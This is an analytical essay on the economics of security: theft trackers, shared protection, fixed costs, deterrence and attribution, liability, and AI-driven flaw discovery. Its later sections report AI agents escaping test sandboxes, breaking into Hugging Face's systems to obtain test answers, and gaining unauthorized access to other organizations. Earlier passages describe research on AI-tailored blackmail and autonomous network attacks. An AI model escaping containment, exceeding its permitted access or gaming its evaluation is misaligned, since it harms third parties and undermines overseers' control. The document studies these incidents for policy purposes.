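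Five years after Lojack arrived in a city, only about 2 percent of the city's cars had a tracker. Even this small share mattered because many stolen cars went to "chop shops", which take cars apart to sell the pieces. If 3 percent of cars have trackers, a shop that handles 50 stolen cars a year has a 78 percent chance of receiving at least one with a tracker, and a shop that handles 100 has a 95 percent chance. In Los Angeles alone, Lojack led to the breakup of 53 shops. Rates of other crimes did not change appreciably, so there is little sign that car thieves switched to them.

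The same device had a different effect in Mexico, where Ford installed it in certain new models in four states and advertised which models had it. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' theft reports from 1999 to 2004. Thieves might have moved to states without the program, making those states an unreliable comparison group, so the study compared thefts before and after the program began, allowing for trends in each state.

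Theft of the protected cars fell by 48 percent, or about 119 cars a year. Thefts of the same models in other states rose by about 22 a year, so nearly a fifth of the prevented thefts moved there. There was no clear sign that thieves switched to other models, perhaps because buyers of stolen parts wanted them for particular cars.

The size of the displacement is less certain than the fall in theft. An earlier version, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), concluded that most of the prevented thefts moved to other states. The final estimate still suggests that displacement can be far from complete when moving is difficult for thieves.

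A rule that protects everyone leaves thieves fewer unprotected targets. The European Union required an electronic immobilizer, which stops a thief from starting the engine, in all new cars from 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard estimated that the requirement cut the probability of car theft in the Netherlands by half on average between 1995 and 2008, after accounting for displacement to cars without the device.

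### When a neighbor's neglect makes protection pointless

Harm can also reach an owner through a careless neighbor. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, modeled airlines that transfer bags to each other's planes without checking them again. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline.

In their example, a loss costs $1,000 and screening costs $185. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20 percent chance of a loss from its own bags. A partner that doesn't screen adds a 10 percent chance of a loss from transferred bags. The table shows one airline's expected cost.

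| | Partner screens | Partner doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| Airline screens | $185 | $285 |
| Airline doesn't screen | $200 | $280 |

The bottom right figure is $280 rather than $300 because an airline can lose the plane only once. Screening is $15 cheaper than not screening if the partner screens, but $5 more expensive if the partner doesn't. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both airlines screen and one in which neither does. Each would be $95 better off if both screened, but neither can bring that about alone. A fine of slightly more than $5 for not screening would lead both to screen, so neither would have to pay it.

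The problem is worse in computer networks, because one infected machine can infect all the others, whereas a bomb can destroy only one plane. With the same figures, an owner whose neighbors are all protected would pay up to $200 for protection against outside attack. That maximum falls to $180 with one unprotected neighbor, $70 with ten, and about $1 with fifty, and it approaches zero as the number grows.

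The process can also run in reverse. If protection costs $100, an owner in this example will buy it when at most six neighbors are unprotected. So in a network of 51 computers, once only seven are unprotected, those seven owners have a reason to buy protection too. The difficult part is getting the first 44 to buy it. Kunreuther and Heal suggested that an industry association could help, for example by having its members refuse bags from airlines that don't screen.

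### Why the same protection costs a small owner a larger share

Some security costs hardly depend on how much there is to protect. Keeping one guard on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time workers, whether the building holds $1 million of goods or $100 million. A square plot with sides of 100 meters needs 400 meters of fence, and one with a hundred times the area needs only ten times as much.

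Suppose adequate protection costs $50,000 a year plus 1 percent of the owner's holdings.

| Holdings | Cost of protection | Required share |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1,050,000 | 1.05% |
| $10 million | $150,000 | 1.5% |
| $1 million | $60,000 | 6% |
| $100,000 | $51,000 | 51% |

Below about $50,500, protection would cost more than everything the owner has. The security analyst Wendy Nather coined the term "security poverty line" for the level below which an organization cannot afford to protect itself effectively. In this example, owners fall below that line well before protection would bankrupt them. An owner with $100,000 who expects to lose $20,000 a year without protection would be foolish to pay $51,000 to prevent it. Protection would take 51 percent of the owner's wealth, so if partial protection isn't available, the owner will choose to spend nothing.

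If small companies bought the same protection as large ones, their security budgets should be larger relative to their size. But Avasant's *IT Security Making Up More of the IT Budget* found that the share of technology operating budgets spent on security varied little with size. Small organizations spent 6.3 percent, midsize ones 7.1 percent, large ones 7.0 percent and very large ones 6.9 percent.

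This could mean that fixed costs matter less than the example suggests, because small companies can rent software by the user and share a security service with others. It could also mean that small companies go without some protections. At 6.3 percent, a company that spends $500,000 a year on technology has $31,500 for security, which wouldn't pay for one full-time specialist in the United States. At nearly the same share, 6.9 percent, a company that spends $50 million has $3.45 million, enough for a team.

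IANS's *How Do You Compare?* (2025), a survey of small and midsize companies, favors the second explanation. It concluded that security costs "don't easily scale down". Staff, the largest item in the average security budget, took up an even larger share at smaller companies, especially those that didn't hire an outside firm to run their security. Staff costs are hard to divide because a part-time specialist cannot watch a network all day. A proper test would compare losses as well as spending across companies of different sizes.

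### Why many small owners were not worth attacking

Many small owners have managed with little protection because robbing them was unprofitable. An attack is worthwhile only if its chance of success times the value of the loot exceeds its cost. If an attack costs $10,000 and succeeds 10 percent of the time, only targets holding more than $100,000 are worth attacking. If the cost falls to $100 and the success rate stays the same, that threshold falls to $1,000.

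If an attacker could take $50,000 from a shop and each attempt costs $10,000, the attacker would not profit on average as long as fewer than 20 percent of attempts succeed, which may require no more than ordinary locks. If an attempt costs only $100, the shop has to keep the success rate below 0.2 percent.

Under the exponential formula used for entry points, making an attack a hundred times less likely to succeed requires another 4.6 units of spending at each entry point, whether the owner is a shop with $50,000 at stake or a company with $10 million. If the two have the same number of entry points, the extra spending takes up a share of the shop's holdings 200 times as large as the company's. Cheaper attacks are therefore hardest on owners who had relied on being too small to be worth attacking.

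Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) that AI could lower the cost of an attack by doing work that a skilled person used to do for each victim. Criminals have tended either to use one generic method on millions of people or to put a lot of work into a few rich targets. A language model could read each victim's files and adapt the demand to what it found. Carlini and colleagues tested this on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, and a model working without human help found an affair that a blackmailer could have used. They thought some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely in 2025, but expected the cost to fall.

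By the following spring, AI could carry out longer attacks by itself. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It was the first model to complete every step, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by a policy research institute. The testers concluded that the model could attack small company networks with weak security on its own. In early 2026, a single attacker reportedly used AI to break into nine Mexican government organizations in under two months.

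Neither result shows how often criminals now attack small businesses, and the cost of a whole crime may fall much less than the cost of its computer work. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* points out that an attacker must also launder the money and may need to hire skilled people. If $4,000 of the original $10,000 went to laundering and AI made everything else free, the smallest worthwhile target would hold $40,000 rather than $1,000. Attackers who try the same method on more victims are also more likely to be noticed, but only if the victims or their security companies share what they see.

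### Sharing the fixed cost

Small owners can lower their required share by buying protection together. If 1,000 owners holding $100,000 each split the $50,000 fixed cost, each pays $50 plus 1 percent of its holdings. That comes to $1,050, or 1.05 percent, the same share that an owner of $100 million pays alone.

Cloud providers, which run other companies' software and store their data, work much like this. One team can watch the machines of thousands of customers. Golden Gate Institute notes that a security company can also notice an attack on one customer and block it for the rest. Each customer still has to manage its own accounts and respond to warnings, and a small company may have nobody to do that.

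Automatic updates spread the cost of fixing a flaw even further, because the software maker writes the fix once and every user gets it without hiring anyone. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organizations that run industrial equipment, in which 48 percent named a lack of staff or expertise as a main obstacle to installing fixes and 47 percent named worries about downtime. Automatic updates solve the staffing problem but not the downtime, so they work less well for machines that can't stop. Protection that the manufacturer builds in, like the European immobilizer, also reaches people who would never have chosen to buy it.

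Insurance spreads losses among many owners, but it doesn't always lead them to buy protection. In the airline example, an insurer that covers only one airline, and knows the other doesn't screen, can lower the premium by only $180 if the insured airline screens. Screening costs $185, so the airline doesn't screen. Kunreuther and Heal pointed out that an insurer covering both airlines could require both to screen and lower each premium by the full $200. Insurance can also make owners careless, unless the insurer checks their precautions or makes them pay part of any loss.

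Car insurers faced the same problem with Lojack. Some offered discounts for it, but Ayres and Levitt judged the discounts to be well below the level best for society. An insurer with a small share of the market would have been paying for a fall in theft that mostly benefited its competitors' customers.

### Why size helps states

The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore apply similar reasoning to countries in *The Size of Nations* (2003). A larger country can spread the cost of its armed forces over more taxpayers. If a basic air defense system costs $2 billion a year, it costs each person $2,000 in a country of 1 million people and $20 in a country of 100 million. But people in a larger country tend to disagree more about what their government should do. The savings on defense are a stronger reason to stay together when the world is dangerous, so regions that want their own policies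 can more easily leave when it is peaceful.

Alesina and Spolaore showed in *Conflict, Defense Spending, and the Number of Nations* (2006) that the breakup of countries limits how much a more peaceful world saves on arms. Suppose a country of 10 million people spends $1 billion on fixed defense costs and $900 per person on the rest, a total of $10 billion. If the threat falls and the cost per person halves, the total drops to $5.5 billion. If the country then splits in two, each half has to pay the fixed cost, so the combined total rises to $6.5 billion and the saving shrinks from $4.5 billion to $3.5 billion.

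An alliance lets small states share some of these costs without merging, but they then have to rely on their allies' promises. If members come to doubt their protector, as European governments recently have, they must rebuild some of the defenses the alliance had let them go without.

### The price of relying on a protector

Relying on a shared provider is also expensive when that provider has no competitors. The owner with $100,000 who faces $20,000 a year in expected losses would accept shared protection at any price below $20,000, even if supplying it costs only $1,050. Competition would push the price down, but the fixed costs that make sharing worthwhile also make it hard for new providers to start. A customer that has dismissed its own security staff and moved its records to the provider can't easily leave.

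Owners who share a provider's protection are also exposed to the same failures. Suppose 1,000 owners each have an independent 5 percent chance of losing everything in a given year. About 50 of them will be ruined, and there is almost no chance that half of them will be. If they all move to a provider with a 1 percent chance of a complete breach, the average loss falls by four fifths, but there is now a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 are ruined at once. The move is clearly better for each owner, but it may not be better for a country whose hospitals all use the same provider.

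Such a failure can happen without an attacker. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. Testing updates for longer would have reduced that risk but left customers exposed to new attacks in the meantime.

The provider is also a much richer target than any of its customers. If 1,000 owners with $100,000 each put their property in one place, an attacker with a 10 percent chance of taking all of it could spend up to $10 million on the attempt, compared with $10,000 for an attack on a single owner. Sharing is worthwhile only if the joint defenses can stop an attacker with that much to spend.

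Any large owner has this problem, and usually has more people who can make a mistake. The false requests that had a 63 percent chance of fooling someone at a company of 1,000 would have a 1 percent chance at a company of ten. Staff at a small firm who all know each other may also recognize a false request more easily. Size lowers the required share when the savings on fixed costs outweigh the extra entry points and the stronger attackers that a larger prize attracts.

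### Who received defensive AI first

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, to participants in a program called Project Glasswing. The first partners were mostly large technology companies, and more than 40 other organizations received access. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations. Volunteers often maintain open-source software, which anyone may use and modify.

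Starting with large software makers makes sense because they write the operating systems and browsers that small owners use, so one fix can protect millions of people who have never heard of the program. Keeping the model from the public also keeps it from criminals. But how much a small owner benefits depends on what software it runs and whether the fix reaches its machines.

IAPS said the program might leave behind the maintainers of open-source software, whose work goes into millions of other products. The full list of participants was not public, so outsiders could not tell how much of the help reached these maintainers. The model cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and independent researchers were unlikely to spend thousands of dollars looking for flaws in projects that could pay them little or nothing.

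The other group was makers of equipment that controls power grids, water plants and factories. Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric did not appear to be among the participants. Much of this equipment is old, and its makers may no longer issue fixes, so finding more flaws would not by itself make its owners safer. IAPS proposed a separate version of Glasswing for industrial equipment, and public funding to find and fix flaws in open-source software.

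Restricting access gives defenders only a limited head start. In spring 2026, IAPS estimated that Chinese models could match Mythos by that November or sooner. Yet many systems at hospitals and public utilities go months or years without available fixes. A large company with its own security team can use the head start to install fixes, but a small clinic may still be running the old software when attackers get a comparable model.

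## When identifying and punishing attackers can replace defense

A clinic with old software and no security staff may still be safe if attackers expect the police to catch them. This is deterrence by punishment, which discourages attacks by threatening to punish the attacker afterwards. It depends on attribution, which means identifying the attacker with enough confidence to act.

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated crime as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offense if it promises more than they could get by using their time and money in other ways. For an attacker who cares only about the average result, an attack does not pay when

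chance of success × gain < cost of attack + chance of attribution × penalty.

Suppose a successful attack gains the attacker 100, each attempt costs 5, and an attacker who is traced pays a penalty of 200. If nobody ever traces attackers, the owner's defenses must keep the chance of success below 5 percent to make an attack unprofitable. If investigators trace one attack in five, the attacker also expects to lose 40 in penalties, and the defenses only need to keep the chance of success below 45 percent. The table shows what this saves if x units of defense leave an e^(−x) chance of success, as in the examples with several entry points.

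| Chance of attribution | Success rate must stay below | Units of defense needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 25% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 45% | 0.8 |
| 30% | 65% | 0.4 |
| 47.5% | 100% | 0 |

A one-in-five chance of identifying the attacker cuts the owner's costs by about 73 percent. The first ten percentage points save more than the next ten, so investigators can save owners much of the cost even if they fail most of the time.

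These figures assume that investigators trace failed attacks as often as successful ones. If they trace only successful attacks, an attacker who fails loses only the 5 units spent on the attempt. The defenses must then keep the chance of success below 8.3 percent, and the owner saves only 17 percent. That smaller saving may be more realistic for many owners, because police rarely investigate when someone tries a locked door and leaves.

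### What punishment costs

If offenders care only about the average result, a 20 percent chance of a penalty of 200 deters them as much as a 1 percent chance of a penalty of 4,000. Because catching people is expensive, the cheapest policy against such offenders would be to catch very few and punish them very harshly. The economist Gary Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the 18th and 19th centuries combined severe sentences with a low chance of conviction.

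People with judicial experience commonly say that certainty of punishment matters more than severity, and Becker cited estimates for seven serious crimes that mostly supported this view. If they are right, his theory implies that offenders like taking risks. Severity also has a limit, because a hacker who owns $50,000 loses no more from a $100 million fine than from a $1 million fine. Prison can add to the penalty, but it requires guards and buildings and takes up the prisoner's working time, whereas a fine moves money from one person to another.

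A society's security spending includes investigators, courts and prisons, although they don't appear in any owner's security budget. In 1965, American governments spent $3.2 billion on police, prosecution and courts and $1.0 billion on prisons, probation and parole, according to figures that Becker took from a presidential commission. Private spending on alarms, guards and similar protection came to $1.9 billion. The total was a little over 1 percent of national income, and more than two thirds of it was public money. Some of the public money paid for patrols that prevent crime directly, rather than for punishment.

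Whether punishment is cheaper than defense depends on how many owners share its cost. If a unit of defense costs $10,000 a year, a one-in-five chance of attribution saves each owner about $22,000. That is too little to hire a detective, but 100,000 owners would together save $2.2 billion. Punishment saves them money overall if the investigators, courts and prisons cost less than that.

States that rely on punishment must pay for forces that can retaliate. The US Congressional Budget Office projected in 2025 that American nuclear forces, whose main purpose is to threaten retaliation, would cost $946 billion over ten years. This is about $95 billion a year, or 0.3 percent of GDP.

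Better technology for finding retaliatory forces could make the threat of retaliation more expensive to maintain. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, uses the example of missile submarines, which deter an attack because they are hard to find. As an illustration rather than a forecast, Pruet and colleagues suppose that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. The following decade would then bring a century of progress, and the US Navy would face that change before the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had entered service.

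### What punishment needs in order to work

Investigators must be able to reach attackers as well as identify them. As Lohn notes, cybercriminals often work from countries that protect them from their foreign victims, and some take direction from the host government. Suppose investigators trace one attack in five, but only one in ten of the attackers they identify is punished. The attacker then expects to lose 4 instead of 40, and the owner's saving shrinks from 73 percent to 20 percent. An attacker who expects to die in the attack may not care about the penalty.

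The attacker must also believe that someone will carry out the threat. Retaliation costs the victim more money and rarely recovers the loss, so the victim is tempted to let the matter drop. Criminal courts reduce this problem because prosecutors and judges have a duty to act. A state that wants to punish another state usually has to use its own forces and risk a wider conflict.

Proof of who attacked has to arrive in time to be useful, but a rushed investigation can blame the wrong party. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, describe a series of intrusions into American military computers in 1998, when the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The attackers were three teenagers in San Francisco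 and Israel.

### The dispute over tracing computer attacks

Many officials have doubted that punishment can work against computer attacks. William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2010 that a missile "comes with a return address" and a computer virus generally doesn't.

Jon Lindsay argued in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that pessimism about deterring attackers relies too heavily on evidence from small attacks. A victim that loses something valuable has more reason to pay for an investigation and to retaliate, and an intruder who attempts a more ambitious attack runs a greater risk of exposure. Lindsay expected deterrence to work for the most valuable targets and fail for most others, which would explain why anonymous attacks are common but mostly minor. Major attacks may also be rare because they are difficult or gain the attacker little.

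If Lindsay is right, punishment is least useful to the small owners who most need a substitute for defense. Nobody will spend $50,000 to find out who stole $5,000 from a shop. Spending that much would be worthwhile if one gang had robbed 1,000 shops and the police treated the thefts as a single case.

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan described attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, rather than a technical problem that investigators either can or cannot solve. They argued that how much effort a government puts into it depends on the political stakes. In *Strategic Aspects of Cyberattack, Attribution, and Blame* (2017), Benjamin Edwards and colleagues showed that a victim that knows the culprit may still do better to tolerate the attack, for example because it cannot punish the attacker effectively. By their reasoning, better forensic tools will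 not lead to more punishment if the victim lacks effective penalties.

The Stuxnet worm counts against Lindsay's optimism. It damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site over more than a year, while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage by insiders. Outside researchers eventually found it. Such a large, ambitious operation should have been risky for its makers, but an attacker skilled enough to plan one may also be unusually good at hiding it.

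### When better attribution weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues modeled one defender who faces several possible attackers. The defender receives an unreliable signal about whether an attack took place and who was responsible, so the defender may miss a real attack, react to one that never happened or blame the wrong party. Retaliation makes up for some of the loss if it hits the guilty attacker but adds to the loss if it hits someone innocent.

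In this model, one attacker's behavior changes the risks for all the others. Suppose countries A and B attack equally often, so each is equally likely to be responsible for an unattributed attack. If A triples its attacks, the chance that A is responsible rises to 75 percent, and the chance that B is falls to 25 percent. The defender becomes less willing to punish B, so B attacks more often too. Alexander Wolitzky, a coauthor of the paper, told MIT News that a habit of blaming Russia and China would let North Korea and Iran attack with impunity.

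Attackers can also exploit a rival's reputation to shift blame. According to American authorities, Russian military hackers disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics using North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already an obvious suspect because of its earlier attack on Sony Pictures.

Some improvements in attribution always strengthen deterrence in the model, such as reducing false alarms or detecting more attacks without making the attackers harder to identify. Missing an attack also helps if the defender would otherwise have blamed the wrong party for it.

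Detecting more attacks can backfire if the extra ones are hard to trace. Suppose a government retaliates only when it is at least 75 percent sure of the culprit. Its analysts name a culprit in 40 of every 100 attacks and are right 90 percent of the time. A new sensor lets them name a culprit in 40 more, but they are right about only half of those and can't tell these cases from the first 40. Their accuracy across all 80 falls to 70 percent, so the government stops retaliating altogether.

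Seeking too much certainty can have a similar effect. Suppose intelligence analysts attribute 100 attacks to the same country, and each attribution is 80 percent likely to be right. The government retaliates every time, so it punishes all 80 attacks that the country carried out. A better test then divides the attributions into 50 that are 99 percent reliable and 50 that are 61 percent. The government now acts only on the first group, and about 30 of the 80 attacks go unpunished.

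A defender does better if it can commit in advance to how it will retaliate, but Baliga and colleagues advise against promising harsher retaliation after every attack. The defender may do best to promise restraint when the evidence is especially ambiguous. It should direct its extra threats at the attackers who are easiest to deter, even if others cause more trouble. Attackers are easiest to deter when investigators can readily trace them or when a larger penalty would affect them most.

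Threats may still work when attribution is poor and the attacker cannot check the defender's strength. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) found equilibria in which a defender deters an attack by sending imprecise signals about its ability to retaliate. Both models show only what can happen, without estimating how often a real improvement in attribution has backfired.

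### Tracing engineered organisms

Genetic engineers tend to reuse the same pieces of DNA and design choices, which can reveal where a sequence came from. Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, trained a model on a public collection of plasmids, the small rings of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes. For plasmids it had not seen, the model's first guess was the right laboratory 48 percent of the time, and its top ten guesses included the right one 70 percent of the time.

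By 2020, Ethan Alley and colleagues had raised the accuracy of the first guess to about 70 percent. A public competition then raised it by roughly ten percentage points, in results that Oliver Crook and colleagues published in 2022.

A model that is 80 percent accurate on such a test may identify the guilty laboratory less often in a real attack. Every laboratory in the test had other plasmids in the collection, and none had a reason to disguise its work. If a real culprit's laboratory has only a 50 percent chance of being in the collection, and the model is otherwise just as accurate, it will name the right laboratory 40 percent of the time. A culprit could also copy another laboratory's designs. Even a correct answer identifies only whoever designed the DNA, who may not be the person who released it. The method may also do worse on a whole virus or bacterium than on plasmids.

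The methods are more useful for narrowing a search. With a list of ten laboratories out of more than a thousand, investigators know whose records to check first, and they can then look for evidence strong enough to use in court.

The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 show how slow identifying an attacker can be. The FBI spent more than 600,000 hours on the case. It spent years investigating one scientist, Steven Hatfill, who later received a settlement worth $5.8 million. Genetic analysis then linked the anthrax to a flask at an Army laboratory, and the scientist in charge of the flask, Bruce Ivins, killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him. In 2011, a committee of the National Research Council concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

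### AI agents that attack without their owner's intent

Becker's condition assumes that someone weighs the gain from an attack against the penalty. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI (2026) said the test was meant to measure hacking ability and the agents had been trying to get the test answers from Hugging Face's database. OpenAI had left its usual safeguards off for the test, and the agents escaped the isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software.

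Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The company made the intrusion public on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its staff used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. They could tell that an autonomous system was responsible, but they didn't know which model it used or who was running it. They reported the attack to law enforcement.

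On 21 July, 12 days after the first recorded action and 8 days after the last, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Attribution was fast compared with the anthrax case, but it relied on OpenAI, whose security staff had noticed unusual activity in their own systems. If OpenAI had kept poor records or stayed silent, Hugging Face might have had a detailed history of the attack without knowing who was responsible.

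A delay of that length could be dangerous between rival states. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Edwards and colleagues had considered how an accident could upset an otherwise stable peace between states. An escaped agent is a new source of such accidents because its victim may mistake it for a deliberate attack.

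OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' systems, and so did Anthropic's. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) report in *AI Gone Rogue* that Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to the production systems of three organizations during security tests.

Criminal law fits these cases badly. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that no human at OpenAI intended to break into Hugging Face. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI, and compared the attack to the Morris worm, a program that graduate student Robert Morris released in 1988 and lost control of. A court convicted Morris even though he had not meant to cause damage. He had, however, meant his program to enter other people's computers. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging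 Face* raises the question of whether releasing a harmful system through negligence or recklessness should itself be a crime.

The legal consequences reported by mid-November were inquiries and civil suits. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. A public-interest law group sued OpenAI on 29 September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

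California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition. The state claims that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing but had made only 27 of them public. The 80 or more incidents include some that were not successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the claims. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

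### Whether liability can do what fear of punishment cannot

Civil liability makes owners pay for harm they didn't intend, so it can influence how carefully a laboratory runs its tests. Suppose a test has a 10 percent chance of an escape that would cost other companies $50 million. Better containment would cost $2 million and cut that chance to 1 percent, preventing $4.5 million of expected harm. Having to pay for all of the harm gives the laboratory a financial reason to buy the containment, which it wouldn't have if it paid nothing.

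Liability still requires attribution. The laboratory will buy the containment only if the chance that others will trace the agents to it is above 44 percent. Courts could make up for a lower chance by awarding higher damages, but they can't collect more than the laboratory has. If it has $10 million, containment would reduce its expected payments by $900,000, so it would not spend the $2 million even if attribution were certain. A law could require such a laboratory to carry insurance, which would give the insurer a reason to check the laboratory's precautions.

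Liability may also discourage the kind of admission that solved the Hugging Face case. A laboratory that expects a $50 million bill for coming forward may stay silent. Lawmakers could counter this by penalizing hidden escapes much more heavily than reported ones, or by requiring records of agents' actions that outside investigators can inspect.

Under a negligence rule like the one Varian studied, a court would have to decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's own technical report, the company had missed several signs before the breach that its models were escaping from test environments. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

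Nguyen and colleagues argue that calling the agents "rogue" helps OpenAI by drawing attention away from its managers' decisions. They have a strong case, because people at OpenAI designed the test environment and chose to leave the safeguards off. If other laboratories have the same problem, that is a reason for rules that cover all of them, but it does not show that OpenAI was careful enough.

The money at stake in California's suit may be too small to matter. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, but it could count them differently. California also wants the court to order monitoring and secure test environments, which would probably affect OpenAI more than the fine.

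Compensation for Hugging Face's actual losses might be modest too, since the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to the test. Low damages for a near miss are no problem if the laboratory would pay in full for a disaster. But an escaped agent could do more damage than any company could pay for, so liability alone would give laboratories too little reason to be careful, and governments would have to require precautions directly.

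Such precautions would move some of the cost of security from potential victims to the laboratories. A well-sealed test environment can spare thousands of other companies from defending themselves against the agents inside it. But California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped during training and reached an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. Until laboratories can contain their agents more reliably, other owners will still need to pay for defenses against them.

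## AI and the cost of finding and fixing software flaws

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face first got out of their test through a previously unknown software flaw. Such a flaw stays open until someone finds it, shows that it matters, writes a fix, tests the fix and installs it on every machine that runs the program. The software's maker usually pays for the work through testing, although unpaid volunteers often do it for open-source programs. Users then spend staff time installing the fix and sometimes have downtime. AI has made flaws much cheaper to find but has helped less with the later steps, so reports are piling up at those steps.

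### Finding flaws in a contest

The most controlled measurement comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. According to *SoK* (2026), an academic review of the contest, teams had to build systems that could find and fix flaws in real C and Java programs without human help. The organizers planted the flaws, so they knew what there was to find.

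In the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code. They found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The slides list 70 planted flaws in total, so the systems found 77 percent and fixed 61 percent. DARPA elsewhere reports 86 and 68 percent, which is consistent with the total of 63 flaws given in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. By either count, the systems did much better than in the semifinal a year earlier, when they found 37 percent and fixed 25 percent.

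DARPA put the average cost of a successful task at about $152. But a task could be proving that a flaw exists, fixing it or judging someone else's report, so one flaw could take several tasks. The teams spent $359,000 on computing in the final and fixed 54 flaws, 43 planted and 11 real, which works out to about $6,600 per flaw. An owner working alone would probably spend less, because the teams often worked on the same flaws. Neither figure includes the cost of building the systems. For comparison, software makers pay outside researchers "bug bounties" ranging from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a flaw.

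The systems found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted, 12 in Java programs and 6 in C programs. They fixed 11 of these, all in Java. The lack of fixes for C is a serious gap because much of the software in operating systems and devices is written in C.

DARPA then offered the finalists $1.4 million to use their systems on important software, with a limit of $10,000 per project. The finalists had found 83 flaws by March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Even if DARPA paid out all the money, it spent an average of less than $17,000 per flaw.

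### What Mythos Preview found

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April 2026, produced far more reports. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not trained it specifically for security work. One flaw it found had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years.

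Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6.

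Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed that 91 percent were real flaws and 62 percent were serious. Anthropic has an interest in making its model look good, and outsiders cannot check most of its partners' results until the details become public. Mozilla's count is more convincing because Mozilla released the fixes.

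Other companies have also been fixing many more flaws. Microsoft released more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 through its November update, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The November update contained nearly 1,100, and one release of Google's Chrome browser fixed more than 200. Hackaday credits AI tools, although these totals don't separate flaws that AI found from the rest.

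### Checking which flaws matter

A reported flaw may be a false alarm or too minor to need an urgent fix. The most convincing proof that a flaw matters is an attack that exploits it in a test. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared about fifteen benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing such attacks. This advance helps defenders decide which flaws to fix first, but it also lowers the cost of a real attack.

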